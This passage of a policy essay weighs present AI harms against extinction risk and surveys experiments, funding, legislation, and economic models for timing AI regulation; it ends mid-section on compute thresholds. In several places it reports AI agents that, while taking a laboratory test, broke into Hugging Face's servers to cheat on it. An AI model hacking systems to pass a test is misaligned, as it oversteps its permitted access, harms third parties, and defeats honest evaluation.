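Many researchers who had documented AI's present harms also wanted early regulation, but they rejected the argument for it that became prominent in 2023. They thought combining discrimination and extinction in one argument would draw attention, money and legislation away from people AI was already hurting.

The first footnote of the Future of Life Institute's pause letter lists research showing that AI poses profound risks, including "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), a paper on the harms of large language models. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, rejected the letter in a reply published on 31 March 2023 through DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru had founded. They called the letter's risks hypothetical and traced them to *longtermism*, a school of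 thought that gives great moral weight to the far future. The real harms, they wrote, were the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They also thought talk of "digital minds" hid who was responsible, since companies build these systems and should answer for what they produce. Mitchell told a reporter that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

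The four researchers exaggerated when they wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, because its signatories had asked for measures including watermarks and liability. But nothing in the letter would have helped exploited workers, and a pause on models larger than GPT-4 would have left every existing system running.

Other critics argue that talk of extinction benefits AI companies. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Bender and Alex Hanna argue that corporate laboratories use research on imaginary scenarios to "misdirect regulatory attention". Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) suggests that scary stories are also good advertising, and cites one about GPT-4 that OpenAI published without mentioning the human prompts and interventions behind it. In *How “existential risk”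 became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts AI companies with tobacco companies, which answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI companies instead point to a bigger future harm, which makes present harms look small and makes the companies look like the only people who can handle the danger.

However, a warning can be true even if companies profit from it. Brauner and Chan (2023), who helped to collect signatures for the extinction statement, pointed out in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that most signatories were academics who did not work for industry. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) makes a better argument, which doesn't depend on anyone's motives. A reckless or malicious person with AI could probably do anything a rogue AI might do, and do it sooner, so other AI risks are as important and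 much more urgent.

### When attention is scarce

Whether the warnings distract anyone is a factual question, and the answer may differ for the public, funders and legislators. An experiment can test whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. Grants would show any loss of research money, and the laws legislators pass would show any change in their priorities.

It isn't enough to point out that attention and money are limited. If A is the total that goes to AI's harms and s is the share that goes to extinction, present harms get

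A × (1 − s)

Suppose warnings of extinction raise extinction's share of the attention paid to AI's harms from nothing to 20%. If total attention stays the same, present harms get a fifth less than before. If the warnings also make people more interested in AI's harms generally, and total attention rises by 30%, present harms get 4% more than before (1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04). Critics of the warnings usually assume that total attention is fixed, while defenders assume that it grows.

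### The headline experiments

The best evidence on public attention comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). The two political scientists ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. Some participants read five news headlines, each with the story's opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of one newspaper, so that only the content would differ.

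Reading headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected people's views of immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation. Significance is adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested.

| Study | Participants | AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | Their likelihood within ten years (1–10) | Their impact if they occur (1–10) |
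|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | +0.18, significant | not asked | not asked |
| May 2024 | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | not asked | +0.36, not significant | −0.42, borderline |
| June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | +0.12, not significant | +0.07, not significant | +0.11, not significant |

In the one clearly significant result, people who had read about extinction thought AI *more* capable of causing immediate harms, which goes against the critics' view. The drop of 0.42 in May fits their view but just missed significance (adjusted P = 0.051). Such a drop is plausible, because a biased algorithm may seem less serious to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. But it did not recur in the larger June study. June's reported P value of 0.45 implies a 95% interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as large as May's is unlikely, at least with the slightly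 different questions used that month.

The experiments can't show what years of news coverage do, because each participant read a handful of headlines once. Participants could also rate both kinds of harm as serious, whereas a parliamentary committee with time for one bill has to choose. Hoes told the University of Zurich only that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" make people less alert to present problems. No other team seems to have repeated the experiments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but considers the effects on funding and regulators an open question.

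Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and policy organisations, argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation, and that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, warnings of extinction are a poor distraction from present harms, because they don't hold the public's attention for long.

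### Research money

There is much less evidence on funding. In November 2023, five months after the extinction statement, ten American foundations pledged more than $200 million to work largely on AI's present harms. That rules out an immediate collapse in funding, but nobody knows what they would have given without the warnings. A proper test would compare grants to present-harm groups before and after 2023 with grants in a field that did not have to compete with warnings of extinction. Neither Kayser-Bril nor Hanna and Bender give such figures.

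Publication counts give a rough measure of the effort spent on present harms and on extinction risk. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They found 2,959 papers on AI ethics, which deals mostly with present harms, 2,874 on AI safety, which includes extinction risk, and 609 that mixed the two. Ethics research has therefore not dwindled at these conferences. But the count omits preprints, where much safety research appears, and a paper from a rich laboratory may cost many times as much as one from a university. Ethics and safety together made up about 6% of all the papers, so both fields compete for talent far more with the rest of AI research than with each other.

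Researchers in the two fields mostly ignore each other. Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to classify about 3,500 papers by how they dealt with the other field. It put 95.4% under disengagement and only 32 papers under open confrontation, so the public quarrel is rare in the research literature. Because both fields work on transparency and weak governance, their separation may lead each to spend time rediscovering what the other already knows.

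### What legislators did

Kayser-Bril cites a sequence of events as his evidence on legislation. The European Commission's 2021 documents did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In September 2023 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement, then praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Later she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. The Act's timetable seems to support him, since duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, while duties for hiring software were delayed until December 2027.

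The dates support the distraction argument less than they first appear to. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* reports that governments had moved away from existential risk by the Paris summit of February 2025. The Commission proposed its delay nine months later. If warnings of extinction had been holding back rules on present harms, those rules should have done better once governments paid less attention to the warnings. They did worse, which suggests that the main obstacle was the wish for economic growth.

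American laws don't show a consistent pattern of distraction either. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud and privacy as well as dangerous models, and President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025. Congress passed a law that year against publishing sexual images without consent, including AI fakes, but none to license frontier models. In the autumn of 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law on catastrophic risk and, two weeks later, vetoed a bill to restrict the use of AI in disciplining and dismissing workers. On the day of the veto he signed a law to protect users of companion chatbots.

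The critics have a stronger case about who gets to advise governments. Human Rights Watch's *US* (2023) reports that the group and 86 other organisations asked Congress to focus on AI's current impacts and consult the communities affected. AI Now Institute's *AI Now Joins Civil Society Groups in Statement Calling for Regulation* warned that treating a narrow part of the industry as the main experts on risk would produce rules "not fit for purpose". Laws on both kinds of harm wouldn't answer this complaint if AI companies had the most say in writing them.

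### Shared causes and joint lists

Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors claimed in October 2023 that present and emerging risks often share mechanisms and solutions. One of their two sources, an article by Brauner and Chan, attributes both kinds of risk to engineers not knowing how to make AI systems reliably do what they intend, and to competition and weak accountability, which lead organisations to use systems before checking them properly. Brauner and Chan's examples include American hospital software that treated cost as a measure of need, and the Dutch tax authority's risk model. They proposed public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human control of critical decisions, and more money for safety and for research on social impacts. They also admitted that work on present harms sometimes differs from work on extinction.

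The hospital example fits their first cause only loosely. The software did what its manufacturer had asked, and Obermeyer's team reduced the bias by choosing a different target. No such simple correction exists for an agent that breaks into another company's servers to cheat on a test. Accountability was weak in the Dutch case, but competition can't have been the reason, since a tax authority has no competitors.

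The October paper's other source was the Center for AI Safety's *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms*, a one-page list of three policies: legal liability, scrutiny of general-purpose models throughout their development, and human oversight of automated systems. The centre took the first two from the AI Now Institute, which is firmly on the present-harm side of the dispute, so people who disagree about extinction can want the same law. Human oversight is the weakest of the three, because the doctors in Obermeyer's study corrected very little of the software's bias, and OpenAI's staff took a week to link the attack on Hugging Face to their own agents.

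On 25 October, a day after the consensus paper appeared, the youth movement Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the pause letter, made a joint proposal. In *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023), they asked Congress for a federal licence covering general-purpose AI and high-risk uses of narrower systems. Independent evaluators would test for bias and manipulation as well as for loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction. They wrote that AI governance "is not zero-sum". That is true of the text of a law, which can cover all of these risks, but inspectors who spend more time on frontier models have less time to examine hiring software.

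Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* makes the same argument from the opposite side, claiming that concentrating on present concerns would also reduce long-term dangers. Each side thinks its own priorities would address much of what worries the other, and the way to check is to look at particular rules.

### Audits, liability and compute thresholds

*Policymaking In The Pause*, the Future of Life Institute's proposals to accompany the March letter, covers audits, liability and control of computing power.

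Audits can serve both aims, but a single audit rarely will. Someone auditing hiring software compares how often it recommends applicants from different groups, and needs the applicants' records. Someone auditing a frontier model for catastrophic risk needs the unreleased model itself, and has to know about hacking or pathogens. Even a flawless audit of one kind could miss the problems the other is designed to find. Both kinds of auditor need a legal right to access what they are auditing. Workday has kept its bias tests from the people suing it, and Anthropic removed much of METR's best evidence from the published assessment. One law could grant access for both, provided it required both kinds of test and paid for both kinds of auditor.

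Liability also serves both aims, though it does much more for present harms. It most helps people who can prove a loss and have a solvent company to sue. It gives developers a reason to prevent smaller disasters too, including intrusions like the one in July. It is weak against the largest harms because no company could pay for them, and after an extinction there would be nobody to sue.

A *compute threshold*, an amount of training compute above which a model falls under a rule, is almost entirely a measure against catastrophe. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal for regulating the most capable models, acknowledges that severe risks to public safety are one issue among several that need oversight. The Dutch risk model, the hospital software and the small model that Hackenburg's team trained to be about as persuasive as GPT-4o were all far too small to reach any threshold meant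 for frontier models. Thresholds might help a little with the concentration of power because, as Brauner and Chan point out, a government that monitors large amounts of computing power learns who has it and what they use it for. And if a rule makes frontier developers document their models, employers who build on those models may benefit from the information. But a legislature that passed only compute thresholds would not have helped an applicant whom a small program had wrongly rejected.

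## Whether to regulate before the evidence is complete

A legislature that has decided which harms to prevent still has to decide when to act. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the difficulty now called *Collingridge's dilemma*. Early on, a government can easily change a technology's course, but nobody knows which changes will be needed. By the time the harms are plain, factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

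Leaded petrol shows how long it can take to phase out a harmful technology once it is widely used. In 1925 doctors warned the US Surgeon General that lead from exhausts could slowly poison the public. His committee found no good grounds for a ban and asked for more research, which the lead industry paid for over several decades. By the time independent scientists had demonstrated the damage, refineries and engines worldwide relied on lead. The last country stopped selling leaded petrol for cars only in 2021.

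The *evidence dilemma* is Collingridge's problem applied to AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) quotes the first International AI Safety Report's description of it: measures based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared, or make prevention impossible if capabilities leap suddenly. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI also discussed the dilemma in its preliminary report of July 2026. Collingridge worried mainly that a technology would become hard to change, but AI raises the further worry that harm will occur before there is proof.

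### How much proof a rule needs

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill to make developers of the largest models guard against catastrophic harm. He said the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Several members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 16 co-authors also argued that year that the more a policy commits a government, the better the evidence for the risk should be.

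Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that a high standard of proof neglects some risks systematically, because evidence does not build up evenly. Developers choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, so they find a model's open insults sooner than its subtler prejudices. And a system can work well until the day it fails, as the space shuttle Challenger did on nine flights before it broke apart in 1986. (Challenger is an awkward example, because engineers had seen damaged seals after earlier flights and advised against the launch. The evidence had arrived and managers overruled it.)

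Casper and colleagues also see calls for more evidence as a familiar tactic. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence", and in 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called climate science too uncertain to justify drastic steps. S. J. Green, who had been head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues point out that five of the 17 researchers had ties to companies that their article did not disclose. (A later note said that several had unlisted affiliations, without naming them.)

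These precedents show that an industry can ask for proof of harm in bad faith, but not that such proof exists for AI. The case against smoking was strong by 1965, since the Surgeon General had concluded a year earlier that it caused lung cancer. Nobody has comparable evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe. The ozone layer is a closer parallel. Chemists predicted in 1974 that the gases in spray cans would damage it, and the United States banned most such sprays in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. The early evidence against saccharin, however, proved misleading. American regulators proposed a ban in 1977 because the sweetener gave rats bladder tumours. Congress required a warning label instead, then dropped it in 2000, after scientists had found that the mechanism causing the tumours in rats did not apply to people.

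The better argument in *Pitfalls* is that different rules need different amounts of proof. Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from *process* rules, which limit how they go about it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a required nutrition label is a process rule. A lack of scientific evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to require reporting immediately, because the reports provide some of the missing evidence.

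A little arithmetic shows how far the required proof can vary. Acting early is worth the cost if

p × (1 − r) × e × H > c

where p is the probability that the harm is real, r is the chance that clear evidence would arrive in time for the same rule to work later, e is the share of the harm that the rule prevents, H is the size of the harm and c is the cost of the rule. Take a harm of 1,000, and suppose at first that no warning will come, so r is zero.

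| Invented rule | Cost | Share of harm prevented | Probability needed if no warning will come | Probability needed if a warning is 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | 1 | 5% | 2% | 20% |
| Licence | 20 | 40% | 5% | 50% |
| Long pause | 300 | 50% | 60% | not worth it even if the harm is certain |

It therefore makes no sense to hold all AI rules to a single standard of proof. Police, similarly, need less evidence to open an investigation than a jury needs to convict. The table also shows how much depends on warnings. For a biased hiring tool, r is high if somebody tests the tool, and a government can usually wait. For loss of control, the whole dispute is about how high r is. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a sort of warning, but it came from agents that were trying to pass a test and were easy to shut down. More capable agents might give no warning. A reporting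 duty is more valuable than the table suggests, because it can raise r as well as prevent some harm directly.

By 2025 the two sides had moved closer together. The California report, which Newsom had requested after his veto, came out in June. It takes no position on any bill, but it counts simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with past industries as evidence, alongside observed harms. The report notes that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict its effects, but physicists had a tested theory of the bomb, and nobody has one for an AI takeover. In *Science* that July, Bommasani and a larger group argued that policy should help produce evidence as well as follow it.

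Most of the remaining disagreement is about expensive rules that slow the technology down. Economists have tried to work out when slowing down is worth it.

### A model of gradual adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) presents the best-known model of how long society should wait while it learns whether a technology is dangerous. The paper is about adopting AI across an economy, whereas the 2023 pause letter was about training new AI models, but the central question is the same for both.

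Their economy has many sectors, and each can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. There may be a disaster ahead, in which the new technology turns out to have very harmful uses. If it strikes, the sectors that have switched will want to go back, but some will be stuck. Acemoglu and Lensman's example is schools that cannot get rid of chatbots even after finding that they harm learning. Nobody knows at the start whether there will be a disaster, and every year without one makes it less likely. Society should switch a sector to the new technology if

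αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [ Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N / (ρ − g_N) ]

The symbols have the following meanings:

- Q_O and Q_N are the quality of the old and new technologies, and α is how well the new one suits the sector. The left side is therefore the extra output from using the new technology now.
- μ is the current probability that a disaster lies ahead, λ is the yearly rate at which it would then strike, and η is the chance that the sector would be stuck. Multiplied together, they give the yearly chance of being caught.
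- g_O and g_N are the yearly growth rates of the two technologies, and ρ is the discount rate, at which people value future output less than present output. Dividing a yearly sum by ρ − g gives the present value of receiving that sum for ever while it grows at rate g.
- δ is the yearly damage after a disaster for each unit of the new technology's quality.

The terms in square brackets are the losses from being stuck with the new technology. The sector loses the output it could have had from the old technology, and society suffers damage greater than the new technology's output.

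Acemoglu and Lensman set α at 1, the old technology's growth at 2% a year and the discount rate at 4%. The two technologies start out equally good. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, half of the sectors that switch would be stuck, and a disaster, if there is one, takes 20 years to arrive on average. They start with a 20% probability of disaster, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI researchers, because they also want to include lesser misuses. With these values, the condition gives the following shares of sectors that should be using the new technology:

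| Years without a disaster | Probability that one lies ahead | Share adopting if the new technology grows 2.6% a year | Share adopting if it grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |

Adoption is slow in both columns and speeds up only once society is fairly sure that no disaster is coming. Surprisingly, the faster technology is slightly ahead at year 20 but far behind at year 40.

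Early on, whether switching is worthwhile depends mostly on how much better the new technology is. After 20 years, the slower-improving technology is only 13% better than the old one. Even in a sector where the damage would only cancel out the output, switching to it gains 0.13 a year against an expected loss of 0.11, so it is barely worthwhile. The faster-improving technology is 43% better by then, so its gain easily exceeds the same expected loss.

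Damage matters more in later years. In a sector where a disaster would do damage worth three times the sector's output, the slower technology adds 0.27 a year at year 40 and the expected loss is 0.19, so the sector should switch. The faster technology adds 1.05, but the expected loss is 1.72, so the sector should wait. The last term of the condition explains the difference. Damage from a stuck technology grows with the technology, so its present value depends on ρ − g_N. This is 1.4% for the slower technology and 0.2% for the faster one, so each unit of yearly damage from the faster technology has seven times the present value. The abstract of the published version, *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), restricts this "paradoxical" result to cases where damages are large and proportional to the technology's productivity.

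Private firms would not wait this long, because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt the technology in the wrong order. Disinformation, for example, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a separate tax for each sector, equal to the expected damage its firms ignore, would correct both problems. A single tax rate can't correct the order. Governments that lack the information for separate taxes can bar the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some version of this policy improves on no regulation.

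### How much rests on the assumptions

The model works only if the new technology grows more slowly than the discount rate forever, because otherwise the present value of its output would be infinite. Someone who expects AI to raise growth to 10% a year therefore can't use it. As growth approaches the discount rate, the optimal level of adoption in the model falls almost to zero, because distant gains count nearly as much as present ones and delay appears to lose little. Delay would matter more to someone who is 70 now and might not live to see those gains.

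The results are also sensitive to the discount rate within the permitted range. With a rate of 5% instead of 4% and everything else unchanged, every sector should adopt within about 32 years if the technology grows 3.8% a year and within about 36 years if it grows 2.6%. The faster technology then stays ahead throughout, so the paradox disappears. Economists disagree about discount rates by more than one percentage point, so the 30% in the table should not guide policy. The sounder, qualitative lesson is that faster improvement raises both the gains and the stakes of getting stuck.

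Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people are neutral to risk, meaning that they regard a 1% chance of losing 100 as no worse than a certain loss of 1. Most people would pay more than 1 to avoid that gamble, and they might pay far more if the possible loss were a catastrophe. Accounting for this would usually favour more caution. Acemoglu and Lensman cite the economist Charles Jones, who found that the right amount of existential risk to accept depends heavily on how much people dislike risk.

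Competition from a foreign rival weakens the case for waiting. The model has one society with one decision-maker. Suppose that half of the damage in the sector described above would happen anyway because another country uses the technology. A country that holds back then prevents only the other half. Its expected loss from adopting the faster technology at year 40 falls from 1.72 to 0.46, well below the gain of 1.05, so it should switch. Each country can reason this way, although all of them might prefer to wait together. A cautious country can, however, learn from a hasty rival's accidents.

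The model's least realistic assumption is that society becomes more confident in the technology simply because time passes, however little the technology is used. With growth of 2.6%, society in the model should not use the technology anywhere for the first 18 years. The probability of disaster still falls from 20% to about 9% in that time, because the absence of a disaster counts as evidence of safety even when nobody is using the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend the assumption as a simplification and say that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is fully in use. But they accept that early adoption could help people learn, or add to the risk.

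### When use is how society learns

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) changes this assumption and often reaches the opposite recommendation. Its model has two periods. Using AI brings a benefit but may also do greater damage. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of possible uses that society adopts, so society must adopt some uses to learn anything, and adopting all of them would reveal for certain whether AI is harmful.

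Suppose that AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period, has a 27% chance of being harmful, and would do damage of 4 in each period if harmful. People value the second period at 0.9 times the first. If society cannot learn whether AI is harmful, it should not adopt it, because the expected result in each period is 1 − 0.27 × 4, or −0.08. But suppose society can find out by adopting AI fully in the first period, and can then give it up if it is harmful. Society loses 0.08 on average in the first period, but there is a 73% chance that AI is safe, in which case society gains another 1 in the second. The expected total is −0.08 + 0.9 × 0.73, or about 0.58, so society should adopt AI at once despite the expected first-period loss.

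If adoption can't be undone, adopting AI for every possible use would be a mistake, with an expected loss of 0.15 over the two periods. Society should still adopt AI for a little under half of its possible uses, as an experiment. A more optimistic society that would otherwise have adopted AI everywhere should hold back somewhat, for the reason Acemoglu and Lensman give. When laboratories can find the harms without any public use, society learns nothing extra by adopting early, and Gans agrees that learning never justifies faster adoption in that case.

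The right model for AI depends on the harm. Obermeyer's team found the bias in the hospital software by examining the records of patients it had scored, and no laboratory could have shown how doctors would respond to the scores. Gans expects laboratory tests to work worst where people change their behaviour in response to AI, as students and social media users do. Developers can test for hacking skill before release, but the testing itself can cause harm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a laboratory test, and they did real damage when public adoption, in Gans's terms, was zero.

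Gans's model leaves out the need to monitor how a technology is used in order to learn from it. The Dutch tax authority used its risk model for years without learning from the families it harmed, and Workday has kept its bias tests confidential. Gans's argument for faster adoption is therefore also an argument for recording and reporting what happens. It holds only if the first bad outcome is survivable, which is a reasonable assumption for a hiring tool but not for an engineered pathogen.

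### A speed limit

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for learning both through use and through waiting. In its model, a firm decides in each period how far to scale up a technology, and it can't scale back down. The firm may know more than the regulator. It is also keener on the technology than society is, because it ignores some of the harm or captures an outsized share of the gains.

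Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on how far the firm may go in each period, which the regulator revises as information comes in. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose itself, given what it knows. If the firm goes up to the cap, society gets what the regulator would have chosen. If the firm stops short, it must have learned something discouraging, since it normally wants to go further than the regulator does, and its restraint is good for society as well. Either way, the outcome is at least as good as the regulator's own plan, however the firm learns and whatever its exact motives. They prove that no other policy offers a better worst-case guarantee. Among policies with this guarantee, the speed limit is also the only one a regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway. For example, a tax that falls as the firm approaches the cap discourages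 the firm from stopping short when it learns something worrying, so the regulator would do better to drop the tax.

The guarantee depends on the regulator knowing how society's gains and losses change with scale, measuring how far the firm has gone, and being able to stop the firm at the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the cap should be, who should set it and how to enforce it. But they show that the case for a cap gets stronger if people can also make the technology safer over time, for example by developing vaccines or doing safety research.

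An assessment written in June 2026 described the 2023 call for a pause as premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and continued scaling had taught people a great deal. The attack on Hugging Face came a month later. It caused little lasting damage, so it doesn't prove the assessment wrong, but it bears on the 2023 signatories' worry about systems that act outside their instructions.

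### Whether time buys safety

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Li Gan (2026) of Texas A&M University (not to be confused with the economist Joshua Gans) asks whether a government can promise both to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe under a ceiling and to delay no stage of AI development by more than a year. A longer delay might let a rival country take the lead. In Gan's analysis, the main unknown is how productive safety research is.

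A laboratory in the model divides its computing power between customers, research to make AI more capable and research to make it safer. Catastrophe means a permanent loss of human control. Part of the danger comes from each month of running a capable model, and part comes from each step up in capability. If H is the monthly danger added up over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is

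P = 1 − e^(−H)

so a total of 1.39 means a 75% probability. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the danger of every later model.

The numerical example covers the 18 months in which AI would go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming the best human experts at nearly everything. By the end, the most advanced model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research would have to halve the danger almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if all computing power goes to safety research, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, 18 at full speed plus 12 of delay. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as in the example (17.2 divided by 30), it is therefore impossible to both stay under the ceiling and meet the deadline.

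Gan's proposed policy is to spend the first year entirely on safety research and then develop AI along the original path, a year late. Because computing power doubles every six months, the laboratory can then repeat its original capability research with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put the rest into safety. This keeps both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as in the example. At that level the probability of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% in the example at full speed. It costs 13% of the value of AI services over five years, and customers get no service at all for the first 30 months. (If safety research is as productive as in the example, a cheaper version of the policy costs 4.1% and also leaves an 8% risk.)

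The 75% risk, the 18 months and the year of lead over a rival are all judgments by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan says these inputs are not estimates, and surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%. The figure for the productivity of safety research also depends on the forecasters, who judged that a system of government risk limits would cut the risk from 75% to about 40%. Gan interprets this system as a one-year pause and works backwards to find how productive safety research would have to be to produce that cut. The fall to 8% therefore follows from the forecasters' belief that extra time can greatly improve safety, so it can't be evidence for that belief.

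The model is more useful for showing when delay fails. If safety research achieves nothing, restricting capability research to 7.7% of computing power raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous models stay in use for longer. Delay late in the period can also backfire, since the models are already dangerous and there is less left to protect. If half of what researchers learn from early models no longer applies to later ones, spending the first year on safety isn't enough to keep both promises, even at the productivity in the example. Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger, so governments that want to slow AI down should also ask how developers would use the time.

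### The cost of acting too soon

Delay also harms people. In 1960 and 1961, Frances Kelsey, an official at the US Food and Drug Administration, kept thalidomide off the American market by insisting on more data, which spared many children severe birth defects. But the agency's caution also made American heart patients wait years longer than Europeans for some beta blockers. The victims of such delays are harder to identify than those of a harmful drug, because few families know that a drug already on sale abroad might have saved a relative. If AI speeds up medical research, a rule that holds AI back will also cause deaths that are hard to trace to the rule.

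The size of the loss depends on what the rule stops. Fan and Nguyen's estimate that AI saves time worth 3.4% of GDP covers tools people already have. A pause on training more capable models would leave those tools in place, and firms could keep learning to use them. It would delay only the benefits the next models would have added, so treating the whole value of AI as the loss from a rule on frontier models exaggerates that loss. A ban on using AI in hospitals, by contrast, would forgo benefits immediately.

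Even the prospect of regulation can discourage innovation. Gans cites a study by Galasso and Luo in which patents on medical implants fell by 35% after it became possible that product liability would be extended. A fall in patents doesn't necessarily mean an equally large loss for patients, and some of the abandoned products may have been dangerous. But developers who can't predict the rules have a reason to hold back safe products too.

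Early rules may also fit badly, because lawmakers write them for the technology that exists at the time. In 1865 the British Parliament required somebody to walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle, at first carrying a red flag. Parliament was thinking of heavy steam engines, but the rule also covered the light motor cars that appeared 20 years later, and they were not exempted until 1896. The draft of the EU's AI Act had a similar problem with general-purpose models, though legislators fixed it before the Act passed.

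A rule that is hard to repeal needs much better evidence at the outset. In the earlier arithmetic, a licence costing 20 was worthwhile if the harm was at least 5% likely. Suppose the licence costs 20 a year and the rule stays in force for ten years, even if it proves useless sooner, because companies that have paid to comply want to keep new competitors out. The total cost is then 200, and the licence is worthwhile only if the harm is at least 50% likely. Bommasani and colleagues argue for acting early partly because the first choices about a technology tend to last, as the early design of the internet did, but the first choices about regulation tend to last too.

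Some critics fear that even reporting duties will lead to heavier rules. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the reports persuaded lawmakers, which is a proper use of evidence. Their answer is fair but incomplete, because an agency that collects reports also acquires staff and a budget that depend on there being something to report.

Collingridge advised favoring decisions that are easy to correct. Governments did something like this to protect the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 began with limited cuts to ozone-depleting chemicals and required its members to reassess them at least every four years, and they tightened the cuts as the evidence grew. For AI, Bommasani and colleagues recommend letting officials change the thresholds that decide which models a rule covers, and replace the metric behind those thresholds if it stops tracking risk. A law can also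 expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. But a company that expects a rule to lapse has less reason to invest in complying with it, and a deadlocked legislature may fail to renew a good rule.

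## Rules that let governments see what is being built

Reporting duties are easier to justify on thin evidence than a licence or a pause, and legislators have already passed some. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary codes by the Washington think tank CSIS, found the same core in all of them. The developer of a frontier model assesses its risks, takes steps to reduce them, and publishes a document describing how it does both, often with parts blacked out. The rules differ in which models they cover and how much outsiders can check.

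| Rule | Main content | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order, October 2023 | Developers report large training runs and safety tests to the federal government | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Documentation for most models; evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security for the largest | Duties since August 2025; the Commission can enforce them since August 2026 |
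| California's SB 53 | Safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection | In force since January 2026 |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | State criteria for independent verifiers; a register of AI auditors | Newsom signed both in September 2026; the criteria are due by January 2028 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety frameworks, incident reports | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Much like California's SB 53, plus compulsory outside audits | Enacted in 2026 |
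| Trump's executive order, June 2026 | Developers may give the government early access to models | In force, voluntary |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six technology companies promise internal controls and outside auditors | Signed, not legally enforceable |
| SAFE AI Act (the Beyer-Jacobs bill) | National safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks | An outline without a bill text |

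The United States had a national reporting requirement for less than 15 months, and three large states have since filled part of the gap.

### Which models count

Most of these rules apply only above a compute threshold. For a typical language model, engineers estimate training compute as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

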